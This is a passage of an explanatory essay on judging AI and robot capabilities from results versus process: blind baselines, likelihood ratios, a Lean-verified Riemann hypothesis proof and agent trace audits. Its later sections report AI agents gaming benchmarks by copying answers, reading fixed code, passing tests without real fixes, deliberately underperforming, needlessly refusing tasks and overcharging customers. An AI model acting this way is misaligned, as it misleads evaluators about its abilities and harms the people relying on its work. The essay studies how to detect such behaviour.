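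Block did not think this committed him to requiring human methods. He imagined meeting Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, and then discovering that their minds work by different mechanisms. Denying their intelligence on those grounds would, he wrote, be "crude human chauvinism". Like Millière and Rathkopf, he accepts unfamiliar methods but rejects the lookup table.

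*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, explains why. Defenders of outcome scoring have a more practical reply. Block stipulates that the machine never gives a poor answer within the length of the test, so a user who wants only good answers in conversations of that length would lose nothing by relying on it. The example shows that perfect results do not prove intelligence, but it does not refute the claim that people who want results should test for them.

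Nobody could build the machine, either. If a questioner could choose among $k$ sentences at each of $n$ turns, the list would need at least

$$N=k^{n}$$

conversations. With a thousand choices and twenty turns, $N$ is $10^{60}$, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. A real system that holds long, varied conversations must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

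An evaluator can tell from results alone that a model isn't just looking up answers, provided that the questions come unpredictably from a large enough range. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and would fit easily on a phone, so a model could use one to score full marks on three-digit addition. There are about $10^{40}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a model that reliably adds numbers of that size cannot be using a table. A fixed set of a few hundred published questions is far too small to rule out lookup.

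Ruling out lookup does not rule out other shortcuts. The blind robot had no stored list of staircases, and its method worked on stairs it had never encountered.

### Products that carry their own proof

People can trust some results without knowing how they were produced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

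The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, the library of mathematics on which the proof builds, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
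4. Every step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the exported proof, and two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument or know how Claude had arrived at it. A specialist told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that Alpöge's outline of the ideas read as if an insane person had written it. The specialist added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

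The communities also dealt with possible cheating, which is a concern about process, by improving their checks of the finished proof. Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that as AI systems wrote longer Lean proofs, some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug in the checker instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless asked to, but the number of bugs people found in Lean's checkers rose sharply in 2026. Breitner responded by writing one of the two checkers that come with proofs of their own. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof that malicious code in the original files could not reach.

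A checked proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, set out the four criteria eight days before Alpöge's release and warned that AI-written code needs such tests before anyone relies on it. In October, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. The post counts 290 theorems with accompanying code and finds about 38 cases in which the code never states the paper's main theorem, according to a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper settles an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would have made the same kind of mistake as someone who takes ten descents as evidence of sight.

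De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should not only be correct but also be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, which they think the AI proofs have failed to provide. That is reasonable, but it is still a demand on the product. Mathematicians can judge whether a proof is enlightening by studying it, without knowing how Claude found it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has started on this in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide that still assumes thirteen intermediate statements without proving them.

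The process matters much more to a claim about Claude. The proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that Claude can prove it by itself, because Alpöge took part. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. By this account, Alpöge set the direction, combining two quite different ideas already present in a simplified "toy" setting, and then found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He gives the example of one chain of constructions in the argument, for which Claude suggested a length that he expects will astonish other mathematicians.

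Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, because the solution needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Quanta Magazine also says that the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. They may be right, but Alpöge's account shows only that Claude had guidance, not that Claude needed it. Similarly, a robot may have a camera without needing it to get down the stairs.

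A defender of outcome scoring would say that, instead of inspecting the process, evaluators should give Claude the problem with no help and see whether it produces a proof. That is good advice for most problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Leo Torres, 2026) summarises an earlier Quanta report that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do with little help, although someone has to have recorded how much help there was. It is too late to run this test on the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof is public and any later model may have learned from it. The record of how Alpöge and Claude worked is now the best evidence of what each contributed.

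A proved theorem stays proved whatever Claude does next, but few other products are like this. A robot that reaches the bottom of a staircase has certainly got down that staircase once, but the buyer wants to know whether it will get down the next one.

### Danger and reliability

The case for scoring results alone looks strongest when evaluators test for abilities they hope a system lacks, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. An agent that gets into a company's network by trying the default password has shown little skill, but it has still gained access. It would be a serious mistake to discount the break-in because a skilled attacker would have found a subtler way.

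Doing a task and doing it the way people do are different capabilities, and which one matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether AI can take over a skilled job may care more about the second, since a strange trick that works on one task may be useless for the rest of the job. Someone defending a network usually needs to know only whether the system can do the task.

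Tests of danger and tests of reliability also treat rare events in opposite ways. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain kind of system on each attempt. An attacker who can try a hundred times, with independent results, succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

Now suppose a delivery robot has a 2% chance of falling on each staircase. Its chance of getting through a hundred staircases without a fall is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. The robot is unreliable even though it succeeds on almost every staircase, so one success means little in a test of reliability, and the evaluator has to worry about the failures. In a test of danger, one success is important evidence, because the agent is dangerous even though it almost always fails.

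The rule that any workable route counts applies only to routes that exist outside the test. In one common kind of hacking exercise, an agent proves that it has broken into a machine by reporting a secret string stored there. If the test's makers have left a copy of the string in a file that the agent can read, the agent can copy it and pass without attacking anything. Agents in real tests have sometimes copied answers in this way. A company's network wouldn't contain such a file, but an agent that searches files for passwords is using a method that works on real networks, because companies do leave passwords in files. Both approaches get the same score, so the evaluator has to read the record of the run to tell them apart. Xuan and colleagues recommend auditing runs that look suspiciously efficient.

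A failed run can mislead in the other direction. An agent might get past every defence, then run out of time or report the secret string in the wrong format. It would score zero, although the record would show nearly everything an attacker needs. This is auxiliary oversight, and here it could do real harm. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can fail a task and then pass it simply because it has room to write out a longer chain of reasoning. They also describe experiments by Hu and Frank on whether language models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Asking the models which of two sentences was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the models assigned to each. A safety tester who relied on a single prompt or a small budget could easily miss an ability that someone more patient would bring out.

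People who prefer to score results can allow for this by running more attempts with larger budgets, and by awarding partial credit for stages such as finding a weakness, getting in and taking control. Partial credit catches many near misses, but whoever defines the stages has to guess the route in advance, so an agent that takes an unexpected route may get no credit until it succeeds.

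## The case for tasks that only the competence can pass

An evaluator who doubts what a pass on the stairs means could study the robot, or could replace the stairs with gaps and keep counting successes. People who prefer to change the course agree that scores can mislead, but they blame badly chosen tasks. If only robots that see the ground can cross the gaps, nobody has to inspect a camera feed or agree on what good walking looks like. The approach also works on a commercial AI model that outsiders can test only by sending it questions and reading the answers.

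### How much a pass is worth

A single pass multiplies the odds that a system has the competence by $(1-s)/g$. This fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the pass rate of systems that have the competence divided by the pass rate of systems that lack it. Evaluators usually have little control over the starting odds, but they can change the ratio through their choice of task.

In Agarwal and colleagues' results, the ratio is 1.00/1.00 = 1 for descending stairs. For crossing a gap, it is 1.00/0.00, which is infinite if taken literally.

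For convenience, Agarwal and colleagues used one controller and camera position on the stairs and another on the gaps and stepping stones. The gap results therefore don't show whether the stairs controller uses sight. An evaluator would have to test the stairs controller on the gaps to find that out.

Changing the difficulty also changes the ratio. The gap between van Marum and colleagues' blind and sighted policies was much wider on high steps than on low ones. Gadde and colleagues ran 100 simulated episodes for each policy on each terrain, and their camera-equipped policy had its clearest lead over two blind policies on the hardest stairs and blocks.

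If the task is too hard, though, sighted robots also fail. *StairMaster* (2026) tested four-legged robots in simulation on hollow stairs, which have no risers. A leading blind policy never reached the top, but neither did Extreme Parkour, an earlier policy that uses sight. The paper's own policy succeeded 97.5% of the time on 55-degree hollow stairs. As with the gaps, failure on such stairs is poor evidence that a robot is blind.

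### When the blind robot never passes

An infinite ratio would make the evaluator certain after a single crossing, and no finite number of trials can justify that. If a blind robot's true success rate is $g$, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-g)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

$$g_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

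The approximation, known as the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 trials. Another method, which goes back to Laplace, gives a single best guess by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so no successes in ten trials gives an estimate of 1/12.

Suppose the sighted robot passes every trial and the blind robot fails every trial:

| Trials of each robot | Highest plausible blind rate | Ratio at that rate, if sighted robots always pass | Ratio by Laplace's method |
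|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 | 11 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11 | 31 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | 101 |

With ten trials each, one crossing raises a 50% probability to about 79% using the cautious figure and 92% using Laplace's. That is much less than certainty but still useful. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* describes a similar problem in medicine, where researchers who see no events in one group often conclude that their sample was too small to learn anything about the ratio of the two groups' risks. The paper calls this unreasonable, because no events in one group and a fair number in the other can be clear evidence of a difference.

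The same calculation works when a system without the relevant information passes every trial. In *STEP*, a humanoid that could not see the steps behind it went backwards up and down 15 cm stairs in all 20 trials. Its true success rate is therefore probably at least 86%, so a pass on those stairs can raise the odds that a robot sees the steps by a factor of at most about 1.16.

These calculations account only for chance variation between trials. Even a thousand failures by the blind A1 would not rule out success by a better blind robot. The denominator should cover every kind of system the evaluator might plausibly encounter that lacks the competence, and a single baseline represents only one of them.

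### Answering without the picture

A blind baseline estimates the denominator of the fraction. It is especially easy to run on multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, because the evaluator can leave out the visual input. Researchers have done this since the mid-2010s, when the first large visual-question-answering datasets came with reported scores for models that received only the question.

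Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran the check on four leading models of late 2025 and six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. They sent each question as usual, but left out its images and did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The title refers to the models confidently describing images they had not been sent. For example, one of them gave a Texas plate number when asked to read a licence plate in a nonexistent photograph.

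The inverse of Asadi and colleagues' measure is roughly the likelihood ratio for a single correct answer. If a model keeps 70–80% of its accuracy without the image, the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.43, so one correct answer raises the probability that the model used the image from 50% to only 56–59%.

Part of this is luck, which the measure does not subtract. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans would keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them. But luck can't explain all of it. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, random guessing would get about a fifth right, while GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 61.5% with them.

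A benchmark's total score can still be good evidence that a model used some of the images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% on MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 university-level questions, and about 45% without the images. A difference that large over so many questions is not due to chance. Asadi and colleagues claim only that current tests often cannot distinguish seeing from skilled inference, not that models never use images.

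The estimate also depends on how strong the baseline is. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Benchmark designers who use such a prompt to find questions answerable without images are therefore likely to miss some.

Training makes a baseline even stronger. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. If the evaluator's alternative explanation for a correct answer is a system like this one, the likelihood ratio is below 1, so a correct answer is slight evidence that the model being tested did not use the X-rays.

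### Training a blind model on the test

Most benchmarks come without training questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers use the test questions themselves before releasing them. The procedure works as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the parts, with no images.
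3. Have it answer the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth, so that every question has a score from a model that never trained on it.

Brown and colleagues then subtract the model's score from before this training. The difference measures how much it learned from regularities in the test. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout and contents of rooms shown in videos, the blind model gained 17.9 points, from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, it gained 13.1 points, from 47.3 to 60.3.

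Some of the regularities are simple. More than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

An ordinary blind test can miss this. The untrained model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions as on MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen to require vision, and both scores were close to chance. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

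Without the pictures, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Training on the questions added almost nothing, and Brown and colleagues attribute the score mostly to knowledge the model already had. Rebalancing the answers would therefore do little for MMMU, although it would help with VSI-Bench.

An honest developer who never trains on test answers can still end up with a misleading score. To test this more realistic case, Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained a video model on them. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer could do the same training in good faith, believing that it had improved the model's spatial understanding.

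They also cleaned VSI-Bench with filters written for each type of question, which removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. This widened the gap between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged on average, so the improvement depended on which questions the filters removed. The improvement was modest. The score with video was about 1.3 times the blind score before the cleaning and 1.5 times after it.

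### A benchmark that largely passes

Much higher ratios are possible. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 522 questions about what people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody has stopped running after a bus. Models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. People scored 93.1%. The strongest of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them.

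These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 8 for a single correct answer, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 89%. The ratio is about 23 for still images (55.6% against 2.4%) and about 4 for videos (51.1% against 11.7%).

Most of the blind successes look like luck. Of the 67 questions the model answered correctly at least once in three blind attempts, it answered only four correctly all three times. The successes were also concentrated on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. Asking such questions several times would eliminate most lucky passes, but it wouldn't catch a model using a shortcut that works reliably.

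The 6.6% blind rate may be too low. Guo and colleagues' blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information, and Asadi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model does worse when it knows the picture is missing than when it answers as though the picture were there. Guo and colleagues also didn't train a blind model on the questions. Still, a better baseline would have to score far higher to close the 47-point gap. Even if the true blind rate were 20%, the ratio would be 2.7, well above the 1.25–1.43 on Asadi and colleagues' six benchmarks.

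Part of the explanation is probably how people wrote and checked the questions. Human reviewers rejected about 85% of the 3,466 questions annotators wrote, mainly because the answer was plainly visible in the scene or open to disagreement.

### Shortcuts that a blind baseline cannot take

A low score on a blind control, where the system answers without the picture, shows that the system needs the picture but doesn't establish that it needs the competence being tested. Guo and colleagues want to measure intuitive inference about what a scene implies. When they had a language model classify 8,573 wrong answers, it attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as which way a person was facing, and 41% to missing or misreading what the scene implied. An evaluator cannot use the blind control to determine how much of the score reflects intuition and how much reflects accurate perception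 of visible details.

The gap course could have the same problem. If its builders had put yellow tape in front of every gap, a robot could learn to take a long step whenever it saw yellow. A blind robot would fail every time, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that crossing the gaps required seeing them.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this with text in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They used SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, they hid a code word in each sentence so that the two words together gave away the answer. A model given only one of the sentences could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding either sentence.

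They found a subtler case in the original data. A baseline model given only the second sentence of each pair got 70.1% of the questions right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the questions the baseline had failed. For instance, the word "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. Other researchers had been classifying the questions that such baselines failed as hard.

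### New systems and filtered tests

Even if no current shortcut can pass a task, a later one might. MMMU-Pro began by removing every MMMU question that text-only models could answer, yet Asadi and colleagues' models got 45–50% of the remaining questions right without the pictures, where random guessing among four options would get 25%. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, SWAG, whose makers chose wrong answers to fool a group of simple models. A stronger language model then solved it easily. Something similar has happened with robots. Siekmann and colleagues' blind biped tended to trip on stairs without risers, but the blind wheeled robot in *CTBC* climbs steps with open gaps between them.

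Evaluators therefore have to keep looking for better baselines, and AI can do some of this work. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes language models that build simple solutions to published research tasks. On nine of these tasks, removing the text of the original paper lowered the solutions' median strength score only from 0.88 to 0.82. A designer could run a search like this on a new test before anyone had written about it, but the search would find only the shortcuts that the language model tried.

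Filtering can discard sound questions along with flawed ones. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any model in a comparison can answer without the images. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Many of those were probably sound questions that a model had guessed, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, the models scored between 15% and 23% even with the images, about what random guessing would give. The model rankings also changed on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

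The questions left after filtering may also be an unrepresentative sample of the original task. Brown and colleagues filtered out 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, and they present the result as a separate test instead of a replacement for VSI-Bench. They also note that designers could drop questions about the size of dishwashers, because it barely varies. That makes sense in a test of vision, but a household robot ought to know how big a dishwasher is, and a test without such questions will underrate a robot that knows this.

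The gap course has this problem too. It is a good way to find out whether a delivery robot can see, but the robot's success rate over gaps is a poor guide to how often it will fall on customers' stairs. An evaluator who wants to know both needs to test the robot on stairs as well.

A blind baseline can show that stairs are a poor test even if nobody understands how the blind robot gets down them. Choosing a better test, such as crossing gaps, is harder without that understanding. Anyone who knows that the blind A1 falls from step to step can guess that it would struggle with a gap. So even people who would ignore process during the evaluation depend on someone having studied it beforehand.

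### What a high blind score leaves open

When a blind agent scores high on a task, a sighted agent's pass is almost no evidence that it used vision, but the pass doesn't suggest that the agent ignored what it saw either. The sighted A1 may well have used its vision to get down the stairs, even though the blind A1 got down the same stairs without it.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a baseline trained on part of the input is a different model from the one under evaluation. The baseline's score shows that many questions can be answered without the rest of the input, but not whether the evaluated model used it.

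Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context, using SNLI and a related dataset. On SNLI, their model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 70% right, and their model that saw both got 91%. The researchers picked examples that a simple baseline could answer and rewrote the context, the first sentence, by hand so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the first sentence put a little girl and an ox in a lush green field, and the second contradicted it by having her ride the ox in a desert. They moved the girl and the ox to the Sahara, which made the second sentence true.

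A model that relied on the second sentence alone would have kept giving the old answer. The full model gave the new correct answer 75–90% of the time for every kind of change except one. When a sentence pair changed from unrelated to implied, it was right only 42% of the time. So the model had learned to use the first sentence, though not equally well for every kind of change, even though it could have answered many questions without it. Srikanth and Rudinger call baselines that see only the second sentence "agnostic warning signs", because a high baseline score means that a model might be ignoring the first sentence, and finding out whether it does requires an experiment on the model itself.

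## The case for examining how each pass was achieved

A blind baseline can show that a pass on the stairs means little, but it can't show what a particular robot did on its way down. An evaluator can learn that from the *trace*, the record of the run. A robot's trace contains its foot contacts and the forces on its legs. An AI agent's trace contains its messages, its *tool calls* (the commands it uses to search the web, run programs or edit files) and their results. People who test agents also call an agent's trace a log or a transcript.

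Evaluators have three separate reasons to read traces:

- **The pass may not show the competence.** An agent may have copied the answer.
- **The system may do harm that the score omits.** The blind A1 got down every staircase but damaged its own hip.
- **The process may be part of the job.** A bank's agent that files the right form without giving the customer a legally required notice has done only some of its work.

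Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, an agent that copies an answer may harm nobody, and an agent that skips a notice may be able to give it.

### Passes without the competence

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not trust an agent's score until someone has studied its logs, though it doesn't claim that logs are enough. Anyone who deploys an agent because of its score infers that it has the capability, that the capability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will be safe. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs, checked their findings against reports from safety organisations, and sorted the problems by which of these inferences they undermine.

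| Inference | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | The score is too high because the agent looked up answers, took shortcuts or tampered with the scoring | An agent "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the code |
| From score to capability | The score is too low because of missing tools, grading faults, refusals or deliberate underperformance | Installing missing software raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
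| From capability to real work | The test's budget is unrealistic, one obstacle stops every agent, or the output is correct but poor | Pop-ups held agents back on web-browsing tests |
| From capability to safe use | The agent takes costly or forbidden actions | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

Some of the most careful counts of undeserved passes come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described CAISI's search through old evaluation logs. They count a pass as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how it was built, so that the result no longer measures what was intended. NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, explains that the measurement is affected when a solution violates the evaluator's intent,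 regardless of what the model intended.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Models | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 faults in real software | Read a later version of the code, in which somebody had fixed the fault | o3 twice | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Made the tests pass without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini five times | 0.2% |
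| CVE-Bench (internal version), 15 tasks on known software vulnerabilities | Crashed the target server by a generic attack instead of using the vulnerability | Several, including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

People at CAISI checked every successful case in these counts, but the search may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds. They are small partly because they are shares of all runs, including failures. Even so, these cases had little effect on most scores. The five undeserved passes raised o4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified by one percentage point.

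Later studies counted undeserved passes as a share of all passes, and some found many more. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a study by Stein, Brown and colleagues in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) relied on public solutions or overwritten tests. In another study, 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks, relied on the project's recorded history of changes. A share that large is enough to change most comparisons between leading models.

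Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. Every model CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count a suspicious behaviour separately in passed and failed runs. If it occurs almost entirely in failed runs, it is not inflating the score, although it may still indicate how the agent will behave in use.

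An undeserved pass can still support a different claim. The agents that crashed the CVE-Bench server showed that they could take it offline, even though they did not show that they could exploit the vulnerability. Someone who runs a similar server would want to know about the crash.

### Rescoring tainted passes

After finding undeserved passes, an evaluator has to decide what to do with the score. Suppose an agent passes $P$ of $N$ tasks, and $U$ of those passes are unearned. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls $U/P$ the *integrity gap*. The evaluator can count the unearned passes as failures or drop those tasks altogether:

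$$\text{zero credit}=\frac{P-U}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{dropped}=\frac{P-U}{N-U}$$

A model that passes 70 of 100 tasks scores 70%. If 20 of those passes are unearned, giving them zero credit lowers the score to 50%, while excluding those 20 tasks lowers it to 62.5%.

Terminal-Bench is a public leaderboard for agents that work through a computer's command line. Its *leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company's agent repeatedly fetched solutions from the internet and put them in its own instruction file. Terminal-Bench rescored those runs to 0. It treats changes made by the submitting company more severely, and removed another company's entry because the agent program contained encrypted solutions. Companies must now supply traces for every passing run, and an AI judge reads them all.

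Giving zero credit for compromised passes can substantially change a ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) rescores four language models this way and averages the results over 20 benchmark entries. The paper deals with test examples that leaked into training rather than answers looked up during a run, but the rescoring works the same way.

| Model | Original average | Zero credit for leaked examples |
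|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The first-place model drops to last, and the bottom two take the top places. However, the new averages are not good estimates of ability either. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.66%, which is six problems. It presumably could have solved some of the other 158 without having seen them, so giving it no credit for those yields only a lower bound on its ability. Dropping the 158 instead would give it a score of 100%, but on only six problems, which is too few to judge by.

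When possible, it is better to close the loophole and run the test again. The developer of the Laguna coding models found that all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable to some degree (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). It removed the leaked code history from the affected benchmarks and ran all its reported evaluations on the repaired versions. It then searched the traces with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating. Both steps were useful because the repair closed the known leak and the search covered solutions found on the web.

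### Failures that hide the competence

Traces can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has to look up bookings, change them where appropriate, and follow a written policy. They examined 13 models using pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task in all five attempts.

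The researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks where more capable agents did worse. Two language models then read the traces of failed runs and judged whether the agent had really made a mistake, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

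Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty half, so removing it was almost bound to double the score. The correction is still important because it shows that half of the test was measuring almost nothing. But the AI reviewers were instructed to examine only runs marked as failures, so they could find good work that the test had wrongly failed, but not bad work that it had passed.

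*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on five other benchmarks. Removing the tasks its audit flagged raised the average score on all five, including by about 13 percentage points on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark.

An agent may also fail a sound task for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 traces from nine models on 71 security puzzles. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several gave up easily on hard tasks. Two made a tool call in fewer than half of their turns, though their instructions required one in every turn.

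### Harm that the score omits

Changing the success condition to rule out harms such as broken parts does not catch near misses. A robot might step on the very edge of a stair a hundred times before slipping once.

Xu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HC2Robot*, measure this risk for a humanoid robot with a depth camera. Each time a foot lands in simulation, they check the ground beneath it at 50 points, spread over a rectangle about the size of the sole. A point counts as supporting the foot if it is less than 2.5 cm below the highest of the 50. The foothold is safe if at least three quarters of the points support the foot, and the *safe foothold rate* is the percentage of footholds that are safe:

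$$r_i=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}\left[h_i^{\max}-h_{ij}<2.5\text{ cm}\right]\qquad\text{SFR}=\frac{100\%}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\mathbf{1}\left[r_i\ge 0.75\right]$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the ground height at point $j$ under foothold $i$, $h_i^{\max}$ is the highest of those heights, and $N_c$ is the number of footholds. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Points with no ground beneath them count as unsupported.

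Xu and colleagues compared their controller with two earlier ones. They trained each controller five times and ran a thousand trials per training run on each terrain. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the safe foothold rate.

| Controller | Stairs | Gaps | High platforms | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking-in-the-Wild | 68.1% / 84.9% | 59.0% / 87.0% | 76.1% / 85.7% | 70.5% / 81.9% |
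| ParkourFormer | 95.0% / 96.3% | 95.2% / 96.3% | 91.2% / 96.6% | 95.3% / 89.8% |
| HC2Robot | 96.2% / 98.9% | 95.6% / 99.1% | 98.8% / 98.7% | 99.7% / 95.1% |

On gaps, ParkourFormer and HC2Robot succeed almost equally often, but 3.7% of ParkourFormer's footholds are unsafe, compared with 0.9% of HC2Robot's. A buyer who looked only at success rates would see no reason to prefer either. Each trial also contains many footholds, so checking them gives the evaluator far more evidence per trial than a single pass or fail.

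Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. It ignores the tilt of the foot and can penalise ordinary slopes. Taken literally, the formula would reject a foot pointing straight up any even ramp steeper than about 8 degrees, even with the whole sole on the ground. The slope figures are therefore hard to interpret. The measure also needs the exact height of the ground under the foot, which a simulator can supply but a real robot usually cannot.

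Forces are easier to measure on a real robot. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, count a *foot stumble* when the horizontal force on a foot is greater than the vertical force:

$$\text{stumble}=\mathbf{1}\left[\,\lVert F_{xy}\rVert>|F_z|\ \text{for at least one foot}\,\right]$$

A foot stepping onto a stair pushes mainly downwards, but a foot that kicks the riser meets a large horizontal force. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a simulated humanoid's controller that differed in how they reconstructed the terrain from camera images. On stairs with treads 35 cm deep, the two older methods had stumble penalties about 7 and 10–11 times as high as the new method's. These are ratios, so the number of stumbles could still be small. The training reward also penalized stumbling, so a controller from another laboratory, trained without that penalty, might look worse on this measure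 than its falls would justify.

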